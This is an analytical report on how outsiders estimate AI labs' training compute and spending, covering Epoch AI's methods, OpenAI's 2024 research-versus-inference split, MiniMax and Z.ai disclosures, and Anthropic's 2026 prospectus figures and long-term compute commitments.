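If a developer publishes the size of a model and its training data, outsiders can calculate how many operations the training took without knowing anything about the chips. For most language models, the number of operations is about six times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the tokens (pieces of text) used in training. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta reported.

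OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One fallback is to estimate the number of chips and the training time. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and a run of 90 to 165 days. That is 86 million chip-hours at the low end and 396 million at the high end. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $170 million to $790 million.

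Another fallback is to work backward from test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and uses it to estimate how much compute another model would have needed for its scores. This assumes that the lab was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. If the lab had found a way to reach the same scores with less compute, the method would overstate both the compute and the cost. The method also doesn't show which chips the lab used, so an analyst has to guess their price.

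Epoch AI used this method for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and got 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations. It also estimated that Llama 3.1 cost $50 million, so at the same cost per operation Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $48 million. Dario Amodei later wrote that it had cost "a few $10M's to train", as *Compute-intensive models* records. The estimate is consistent with his phrase, but the phrase could mean almost anything from $20 million to $50 million.

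Even this kind of estimate isn't possible for some models. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-4.1 and judges only that it took more than 10²⁵ operations, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Epoch AI's table of training costs runs up to Grok 4, but it includes no Anthropic models and no OpenAI model later than GPT-4.

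## How OpenAI's 2024 compute bill divides between research and service

Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute other than the final training runs of released models. It took OpenAI's compute bill from press reports, divided it between research and inference, and subtracted its estimate of what those final runs cost from the research part. This left about $4.5 billion, or two thirds of the whole bill.

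### From $6.8 billion to $4.5 billion

Documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Because the last figure included only part of the research compute cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had spread the cost over two years and had actually spent $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training compute from research compute, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion. Inference brings the total to $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, so this total covers nearly all the computing it used.

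GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive of the released models. Epoch AI priced it from its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of about 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $392 million. (The middle here is the square root of the low value times the high one, which suits ranges this wide.)

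For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of operations. The next table shows what the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges would cost at 30 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Epoch AI's range for training operations | Cost at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | $42 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ | $6 million |
| Sora Turbo (makes videos) | 1 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁶ | $19 million |
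| o1, o3 and other reasoning models | 1 to 30 percent of the two GPT-4o models | $3 million |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1 to 100 percent of GPT-4o | $4 million |

The five rows add up to a little over $70 million, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of about $80 million. Sora Turbo's cost is the least certain, and at the top of its range it would be $187 million, more than twice the total.

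The full division of the bill looks like this:

| Part of the 2024 bill | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | Investor documents |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | Estimate from chips, days and price |
| Final runs of other released models | $0.08 billion | Estimate from operations |
| All other research compute | $4.5 billion | Subtraction |

### Matching a year's bill to the right models

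Epoch AI compared OpenAI's compute bill for calendar 2024 with the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. It set the model window one quarter later because a lab pays for training months before the public sees the model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024, for example, but released it in February 2025. Counting only models that came out in 2024 would have excluded GPT-4.5 and lowered the estimated share of research compute that went to final training runs from about 10 percent to under 2 percent.

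The one-quarter delay is a rule of thumb. GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training run ended, and a small update may take only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it could have paid for part of that model's training run in 2023.

### The assumptions that matter most

The two-year amortization is a guess. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), says the meaning of the $1 billion is "not entirely clear" and mentions four years as an alternative, in which case the same $1 billion charge would imply $4 billion of spending. It is also odd that OpenAI amortized this cost, since companies normally amortize things they own and OpenAI rented its chips.

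The size of GPT-4.5 matters almost as much, because the model accounts for over 80 percent of the estimated cost of final runs. The next table shows how changing one of these assumptions affects the result.

| Assumption | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | $5.0 billion | $0.48 billion | 10% | $4.5 billion |
| OpenAI spent only the $1 billion it charged | $4.0 billion | $0.48 billion | 12% | $3.5 billion |
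| Amortization over four years | $7.0 billion | $0.48 billion | 7% | $6.5 billion |
| GPT-4.5 at the low end of every range | $5.0 billion | $0.21 billion | 4% | $4.8 billion |
| GPT-4.5 at the high end of every range | $5.0 billion | $1.27 billion | 25% | $3.7 billion |

The last two rows are unlikely, because they require the number of chips, the length of the run and the price to be extreme in the same direction. Final runs take at most a quarter of research compute in every row, including those two.

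Epoch AI counted only models that OpenAI had released or announced, so the remaining $4.5 billion would include any large model that OpenAI trained and then abandoned, as well as the trial runs that prepare for a final run. Some costs are hard to assign even in principle. Epoch AI points out that if a lab uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it could reasonably count part of the large model's cost toward the smaller one.

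In 2024 Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and for customers of its Azure cloud. It paid for that computing itself and gave OpenAI about 20 percent of the revenue, so the cost is presumably not in the $1.8 billion inference figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a high estimate for this computing of roughly 25 percent of OpenAI's own capacity. A quarter of the 2024 bill is $1.7 billion, so including it could nearly double the inference figure. Research would then make up 59 percent of the total instead of 74 percent, although OpenAI's spending on it would be the same.

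Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies sell access to its models, and it counts all the revenue as its own. Anthropic's inference spending would therefore look larger than OpenAI's for the same amount of use.

### Later evidence on the split

OpenAI's electricity use gives a partial check on the size of the bill. OpenAI has said that it used 0.6 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI converts to about 384,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate from the $6.8 billion bill is higher, at 506,000. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the gap suggests that OpenAI either spent somewhat less than the investor documents indicated or paid more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed. The documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter of 2024 were forecasts.

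OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron published, show $7.81 billion for research and development in 2024. If $5 billion of that was compute, $2.8 billion remains for researchers' pay, data and everything else. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI spread some costs over several years, in which case the 2024 accounts would include only that year's charge.

The $1.8 billion figure for inference looks too low. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from roughly 35 percent in January 2024 to about 52 percent at the end of the year. On revenue of $3.7 billion, those margins imply costs of $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion for paying users alone. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40 to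 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If the proportion was similar in 2024, OpenAI spent about $3 billion to $4.8 billion on inference in total that year.

A leak supports the higher range. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports, from documents seen by Zitron, that OpenAI spent $3.76 billion on inference at Azure in 2024. Quarterly spending rose from $547 million in the first quarter to $1.47 billion in the fourth. A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that "the numbers aren't quite right" but didn't correct them, according to *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*. The leaked annual figure is also $1.1 billion more than the total cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024.

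The 2025 figures suggest how both documents could be right. The leak lists $8.67 billion for inference in the first nine months, but in the audited accounts only $6.6 billion of OpenAI's Microsoft bill for the whole year falls outside research and development. OpenAI must therefore have counted at least $2 billion of the leak's inference figure as research.

Researchers constantly run models to write training data, test new versions, and do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. A cloud company may classify this work by what the chips were doing, while a lab classifies it by purpose.

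If inference took $3.76 billion of the $6.8 billion bill, research compute would fall to $3 billion. Final runs would be 16 percent of that, leaving $2.6 billion for other research. But the leak doesn't include training costs, so the extra inference spending may have come on top of the $6.8 billion. In September 2026, Epoch AI still held that research took the larger part of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and that the split was roughly even in 2025.

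### MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI's first calculation covered only OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats it for MiniMax and Z.ai, and reuses Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes the cost of their final training runs easier to estimate.

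| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each used less than a quarter of their research compute for final training runs, even though their businesses are very different and OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

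Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs using the same formula that converts operations into chip-hours for GPT-4. They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they set utilization at only 15 to 35 percent for most training. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

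Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Using the middle of the appendix range would make the estimated cost of this part of training about three times as high.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the uncertainties by picking a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the result, and repeating this 50,000 times to show how much the results vary. Within each repetition, every model had the same price and the same utilization for a given type of training. This is sensible because a company that gets cheap chips or runs them badly probably does so for all its models. If each model had its own random price, high and low values would tend to cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is.

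MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to calculate the model's compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's. That is a lower bound, because the research compute still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

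The denominator is also doubtful. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for twelve months, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. The twelve-month period doesn't match any period in MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*, which covers three calendar years and the nine months to September 2025. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in late 2024, the twelve-month total would be about $190 million and the share about 17 percent.

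Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only fees to outside computing suppliers. The company also owns some equipment, so its research compute cost more than $216 million, and final runs probably made up somewhat less than 12 percent of that cost.

Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Such a company can read about what worked elsewhere, or train on a better model's answers, and could then spend more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from them, fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the MiniMax result "suggestive" and the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Even "suggestive" seems too strong, given how much MiniMax's share owes to Hailuo.

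All three shares measure spending, not computing work. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because during experiments researchers leave chips idle while they fix errors or wait for results. If OpenAI's final runs reached 33 percent utilization and everything else reached 15 percent, final runs would account for about 19 percent of the operations it performed but 10 percent of the spending.

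### Why known models don't reveal the research budget

The ratio of research compute spending to the cost of final training runs for released models varies widely across the three companies, from 4.4 at MiniMax to 8.1 at Z.ai and 10.4 at OpenAI. An analyst who knew only that a lab had spent $1 billion on final runs could therefore estimate its research compute at anywhere from $4.4 billion to $10.4 billion, before any error in pricing the runs. Cottier and colleagues used a factor of up to 4 for experiments toward a single model. Applied to OpenAI's $480 million of final runs, that factor would give at most $1.9 billion, less than half of the company's research compute spending.

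The factor also changes from year to year. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, because new reinforcement learning methods gave better results from a smaller model. Those methods needed many experiments. OpenAI's research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so an estimate based only on the flagship models would have wrongly shown the research budget shrinking.

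Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the remaining $4.5 billion as compute for running "experiments", but nobody observed those experiments. The figure is what is left after subtracting the known uses, so it also includes data generation, basic research, unreleased models, idle chips and any error in the other figures.

Research compute would also include most safety experiments. A researcher who trains small models to study how they learn to deceive people uses the same chips as one looking for a faster training method, and OpenAI's reported totals don't separate the two. If safety research had used 1 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, it would have cost $50 million, and 10 percent would have cost $500 million. Outsiders could not have detected either amount by subtraction, because the remainder changes by $3 billion depending on how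 OpenAI amortized a single item.

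## Anthropic's prospectus as a test of earlier estimates

Outsiders had few filed accounts to check their estimates against until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic publicly filed its Form S-1, the registration statement that contains its prospectus. Anthropic had given the SEC a confidential draft in June, and Reuters reported figures from it in September. The public version contained results up to the end of June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added third-quarter results.

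The 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which makes them less reliable than the audited results for 2025 and earlier. SEC rules require audited accounts for a company's latest full years but not for the months since.

### One expense line for compute and none for safety

Anthropic's accounts sort expenses mainly by what the company bought, while OpenAI's sort them by purpose, such as research and development. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on personnel, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. That leaves about $1.7 billion of the $17 billion total for everything else.

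This makes Anthropic's compute bill easier to find than OpenAI's, but it doesn't show what the compute was for. Before the filing, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* listed "cost of revenue, and where compute sits in it" among the questions only the filing could answer. The compute and infrastructure line doesn't answer it, because it combines research and inference compute. Sacra's *Anthropic* cautions that comparing this expense with revenue does not give a gross margin, since the expense includes more than the cost of serving customers.

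Franzen does not list safety as an expense group. A safety researcher's salary would count as personnel, and the chips used in safety experiments would count as compute and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". An investor cannot tell from the expense lines how large those costs are.

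The next table gives the main results in billions of dollars. Revenue comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The 2025 expenses come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which cites the Reuters report on the draft. The first-quarter expenses and loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Operating result |
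|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 12.65 | −8.06 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 6.40 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 10.58 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 17.52 | −0.57 |

*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.334 billion in the same period a year earlier. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

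Anthropic's stock-based compensation rose to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, from $286 million a year earlier, for a staff of about 5,300. If the personnel line includes all of it, cash pay and benefits were about $0.95 billion, less than a third of the line.

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term capacity, about half of the quarter's compute bill, not just the extra Anthropic paid because it bought late. Anthropic said only that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

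### Why the leaks got profit wrong

Press reports before the filing said Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) confirms from the amended filing that the actual profit was $974 million.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Projected | Filed | Difference |
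|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.90 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% |
| Operating expenses | $10.34 billion | $10.58 billion | 2% |
| Operating profit | $0.56 billion | $0.97 billion | 74% |

The projection was close on revenue and expenses and far off on profit, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. The error works out as follows:

Error in profit (%) = (revenue × error in revenue (%) − expenses × error in expenses (%)) ÷ profit

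Projected revenue was 19.5 times projected profit, so each 1 percent of revenue above the projection would raise profit 19.5 percent above its projection if expenses stayed as projected. The extra revenue alone would have put profit 117 percent above the projection, but expenses were also higher than projected, which reduced that figure by 43 percentage points to 74 percent.

The errors in revenue and expenses partly canceled because they were in the same direction. This is common at AI labs, since heavier use of the models raises both revenue and compute spending. If revenue had been 6 percent above the projection and expenses 2 percent below, profit would have been more than two and a half times the projection.

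The expenses implied by the leak were within 3 percent of the filed ones, so it was a good guide to spending. This assumes that the projected profit, like the filed one, counted stock pay as an expense. If it didn't, it should be compared with Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock pay and non-cash donations. Nolan gives the adjusted margin for the quarter as 19 percent of revenue, or about $2.2 billion, nearly four times the projected profit.

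Anthropic gave investors another set of figures in October, after the third quarter had ended. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the revenue in those figures at $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an 11 percent adjusted operating margin. The amendment reports revenue of $16.96 billion and a margin of 15 percent. Its revenue is only 1 percent higher than the October figure, but its adjusted profit is $2.54 billion, compared with about $1.85 billion. The additional revenue accounts for less than a quarter of that difference. The rest must come from lower expenses or a change in what Anthropic excluded, and the two margins alone don't show which.

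The accuracy of an outside forecast for the same quarter depends on which measure of profit is used. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in July 2026, drew on a model that builds up Anthropic's finances by product, price tier and type of customer. The forecast in the title was right for adjusted operating profit, which was well over $1 billion, but it missed the operating loss of $567 million by more than $1.5 billion. A model built from customers and prices cannot predict a $2.0 billion charge for employees' donations, so the miss on operating profit is weak evidence of how well SemiAnalysis estimated the underlying business.

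Long-range cost projections were much less accurate. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* repeats an estimate of $80 billion in cloud infrastructure costs through 2029, based on projections Anthropic shared while raising money. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra reports commitments of $69.8 billion for the following twelve months, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Even if the $80 billion covers only 2026 onward, Anthropic is likely to pass it about two years early. OpenAI's long-range forecasts were also too low.

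### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 can now be compared with Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the same annual expenses as Dina, but both rely on Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The public filing provides a better check on the draft's compute figure. Sacra reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting this from the draft's $7.33 billion leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter. Revenue that quarter was $2.04 billion, or 69 cents per dollar of compute. Tully, working from the public filing, gives the same ratio, so the draft's compute figure appears to have carried over to the final version.

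| 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Prospectus | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | −2% |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| All other expenses | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | −45% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | −23% |

Epoch AI's estimate of compute was close, and part of the remaining gap may come from definitions, because "compute and infrastructure" could include storage, networks and software that Epoch AI did not count. Its estimate of the total was much too low. Epoch AI calculated other expenses by subtracting compute from the total, so most of the error ended up in that figure.

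The total came from a reported loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The operating loss in the prospectus is $8.06 billion, which is $2.86 billion larger, and the difference could have several causes.

The $5.2 billion figure came from a weak source, Anthropic projections that The Information called "optimistic." Epoch AI expected them to be close to the final results because it was already December, but a company can still misjudge its costs or leave some out that late in the year.

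Depreciation probably explains little, because Anthropic rented most of its computing and owned few assets. Even in the first half of 2026, when it was far larger, its capital spending was only $482 million.

Stock pay could explain much more. Epoch AI meant to include it, but projections for investors often leave it out. Anthropic's stock pay was $286 million in the first half of 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. If the figure for the second half of 2025 was between those amounts, the year's total was between $0.6 billion and $2.5 billion, enough to account for between a fifth and almost nine tenths of the gap.

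A large one-time cost is another possible explanation. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company would normally record such a settlement as an expense when it agrees to it, but could easily leave it out of a projection of ordinary results. The timing fits, since Anthropic's expenses other than compute rose from about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025 to $4.4 billion in the second.

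Stock pay and the settlement could together account for the whole gap. If so, Epoch AI's error came mostly from using a figure that excluded real expenses, and only a little from Anthropic misjudging its ordinary costs.

The new figures put compute at 58 percent of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, rather than the 70 percent Epoch AI estimated. That is close to the shares at MiniMax (57 percent) and Z.ai (62 percent). The earlier gap between Anthropic and the two Chinese companies came mostly from Epoch AI's low estimate of Anthropic's total expenses.

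Epoch AI's split of compute spending, about $1.50 on research for every dollar on inference, remains untested. The $1.50 figure falls to about $1.30 if the missing $0.5 billion was all inference, and rises to about $1.70 if it was all research. The true figure could lie outside that range, because The Information's figures for training and gross margin could contain errors that cancel out in the total.

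### The $80.7 billion loss

The best-known number in the prospectus is the net loss of $80.7 billion, which Nolan called one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded. It is useless for estimating what Anthropic spent, because almost all of it came from changes in the value of financial contracts.

| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts | $72.4 billion |
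| Related charge on agreements to sell such notes | $8.8 billion |
| Other items, probably including interest earned on cash | −$1.1 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

The charges arose because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. A note that could be exchanged for $10 billion of shares in February would have been worth about $25 billion by May, and that increase alone would produce a $15 billion charge.

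Cape Fear Advisors says of such charges that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge." It gives the example of a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon recorded in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic preferred stock. The principle holds for notes and other contracts that Anthropic counts as liabilities, but generally not for shares that a company counts as equity, because the company doesn't revalue those through its income statement. Adding up investors' gains would therefore be a poor way to predict the charge.

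Anthropic recorded another $21.9 billion of these charges in the third quarter. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months and describes profit as "still elusive". The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion, and the second quarter was profitable.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half despite its net loss, although Franzen notes that this was partly due to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. About $3.45 billion was left after capital spending. The net loss averaged over $13 billion a month, but Anthropic was not burning cash at that rate.

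The funding-round method, which compares the money a company has raised with the money it still holds, works much better here. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.5 billion since its founding. Its operating losses from the start of 2024 to June 2026 were $11.7 billion, and non-cash stock pay can account for the difference. Its net losses for 2025 and the first half of 2026 were much larger, at $123 billion.

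### Revenue before the cloud companies take their share

Anthropic's revenue is also hard to compare with other labs' revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services and keep part of what customers pay. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense (gross reporting). OpenAI recorded only its own share of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models (net reporting).

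Suppose that a customer pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps $25, and the computing costs Anthropic $40. Both methods give Anthropic the same $35 profit, but most of the other figures change:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Expenses | $65 | $40 |
| Profit | $35 | $35 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |
| Computing as a share of expenses | 62% | 100% |

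A lab that reports gross therefore looks larger and less profitable than an identical lab that reports net. It also appears to spend more, even though the extra $25 doesn't buy chips or pay researchers.

The cloud companies' share is probably recorded under sales, marketing and partnerships, which came to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. That category also includes advertising and sales costs, so if Anthropic records the share there, it could be at most $3.17 billion. Removing the whole amount would lower Anthropic's revenue from $16.3 billion to $13.1 billion and its expenses from $17.0 billion to $13.8 billion. Compute would then make up 65 percent of expenses instead of 53 percent.

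The same choice would affect any estimate of safety's share of spending. If Anthropic had spent $300 million on safety in those six months, that would be 1.8 percent of its reported expenses, or up to 2.2 percent if the cloud companies' share is excluded from those expenses.

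## Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute contracts against their yearly spending

Between late September and early November 2026, accounts of Anthropic's filings put its future compute commitments at $518 billion, $542 billion to $567 billion, about $637 billion, about $800 billion and $895.4 billion. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, about $39 billion a year, Anthropic would take almost 23 years to spend $895.4 billion.

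### Why the totals differ

Anthropic described its main contracts in the prospectus of October 26 but left the total blank (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Journalists therefore calculated their own totals, which differ in what they include.

The table compares figures from a confidential early draft of the prospectus with those from the public version, in billions of dollars. The September figures come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about the draft. Most of the October figures come from Zinner. Parekh supplies the figures for the Broadcom leases and for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

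| Contract | September | October 26 | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud, to July 2033 | 111.1 | 114.5 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon cloud, to April 2036 | 110.0 | 110.0 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft cloud, to May 2033 | 31.4 | 44.9 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| Google chips leased through Broadcom for five years | 161.2 | 161.2 | After a default |
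| SpaceXAI cloud, to 2029 | Up to 84.5 | Up to 120.5 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda cloud | Not included | Up to 86 | Nscale's $45 billion part is conditional |
| AMD capacity | About 20 | Not included | Not reported |
| Total | 518 | 637 | |

The October total matches the $637 billion in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a smaller figure, at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, which is the same total without the Broadcom leases.

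The total of about $800 billion probably includes another deal for Google's AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for that capacity, but left the estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery and price. Adding the upper figure to $637 billion gives $787 billion. Parekh's earlier total of $750 billion, based on an October draft, included up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation, which may cover the same capacity.

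Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gets the range of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the same later capacity to $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027. The $417 billion leaves out $220 billion of the contracts in the October column. Forlini dates it to December 31, 2025, before Anthropic made its first SpaceXAI deal. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts in the September draft add up to $413.7 billion, so the $417 billion may come from an older list in the notes to the annual accounts.

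Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, in the November 2 amendment. According to Rijo, it covers purchase commitments and leases signed "as of and after September 30, 2026". Anthropic had also raised its Google cloud minimum to $121.3 billion, which brings the contracts in the table to about $644 billion. If Anthropic counted all of them in full, the remaining $251 billion or so comes from other agreements. Much of that is probably data center rent, because the commitments run to 2045 and no cloud contract with a known end date lasts beyond 2036. Cape Fear Advisors found one such lease, a 20-year agreement for a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky, in filings by the site's developer, TeraWulf.

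The $895.4 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Including them, as the $800 billion total seems to do, would have brought the figure to more than $1 trillion. Eight days later, Anthropic raised its own total again, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

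### From a total to a year's expense

Most of the $895.4 billion falls due years from now. Radar Digital reports that $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. In the table, the larger figure is assumed to include the smaller one, which is the natural reading of EconoTimes's description of the later amendment.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
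|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The drop after 2030 occurs because Anthropic's cloud contracts start to run out in 2029 and it has not yet signed most of their replacements. The drop doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to shrink.

Even the first year's $69.8 billion is 77 percent more than Anthropic's current yearly rate, but it is not a forecast of expenses. Anthropic may spend more by buying extra capacity at short notice, which accounted for about half of its third-quarter compute bill. It may spend less than planned if suppliers deliver late, since it pays only as they hand over capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Parekh counts at least 47 large US data center projects in 2026 that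 developers delayed or withdrew, or that opponents blocked.

Dividing a contract's total by its length can give a very misleading figure for the first year. Anthropic's contract with Amazon is a convenient example because it runs for exactly ten years, from May 2026 to April 2036, with a minimum of $110 billion. Spread evenly, that is $11 billion a year. But a supplier usually delivers capacity in stages. If spending grows by the same percentage every year, the calculation is:

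First-year expense = total × growth rate ÷ ((1 + growth rate)^years − 1)

| Schedule for $110 billion | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Rising 30 percent a year | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Rising 50 percent a year | $1.0 billion | $4.9 billion | $37.3 billion |

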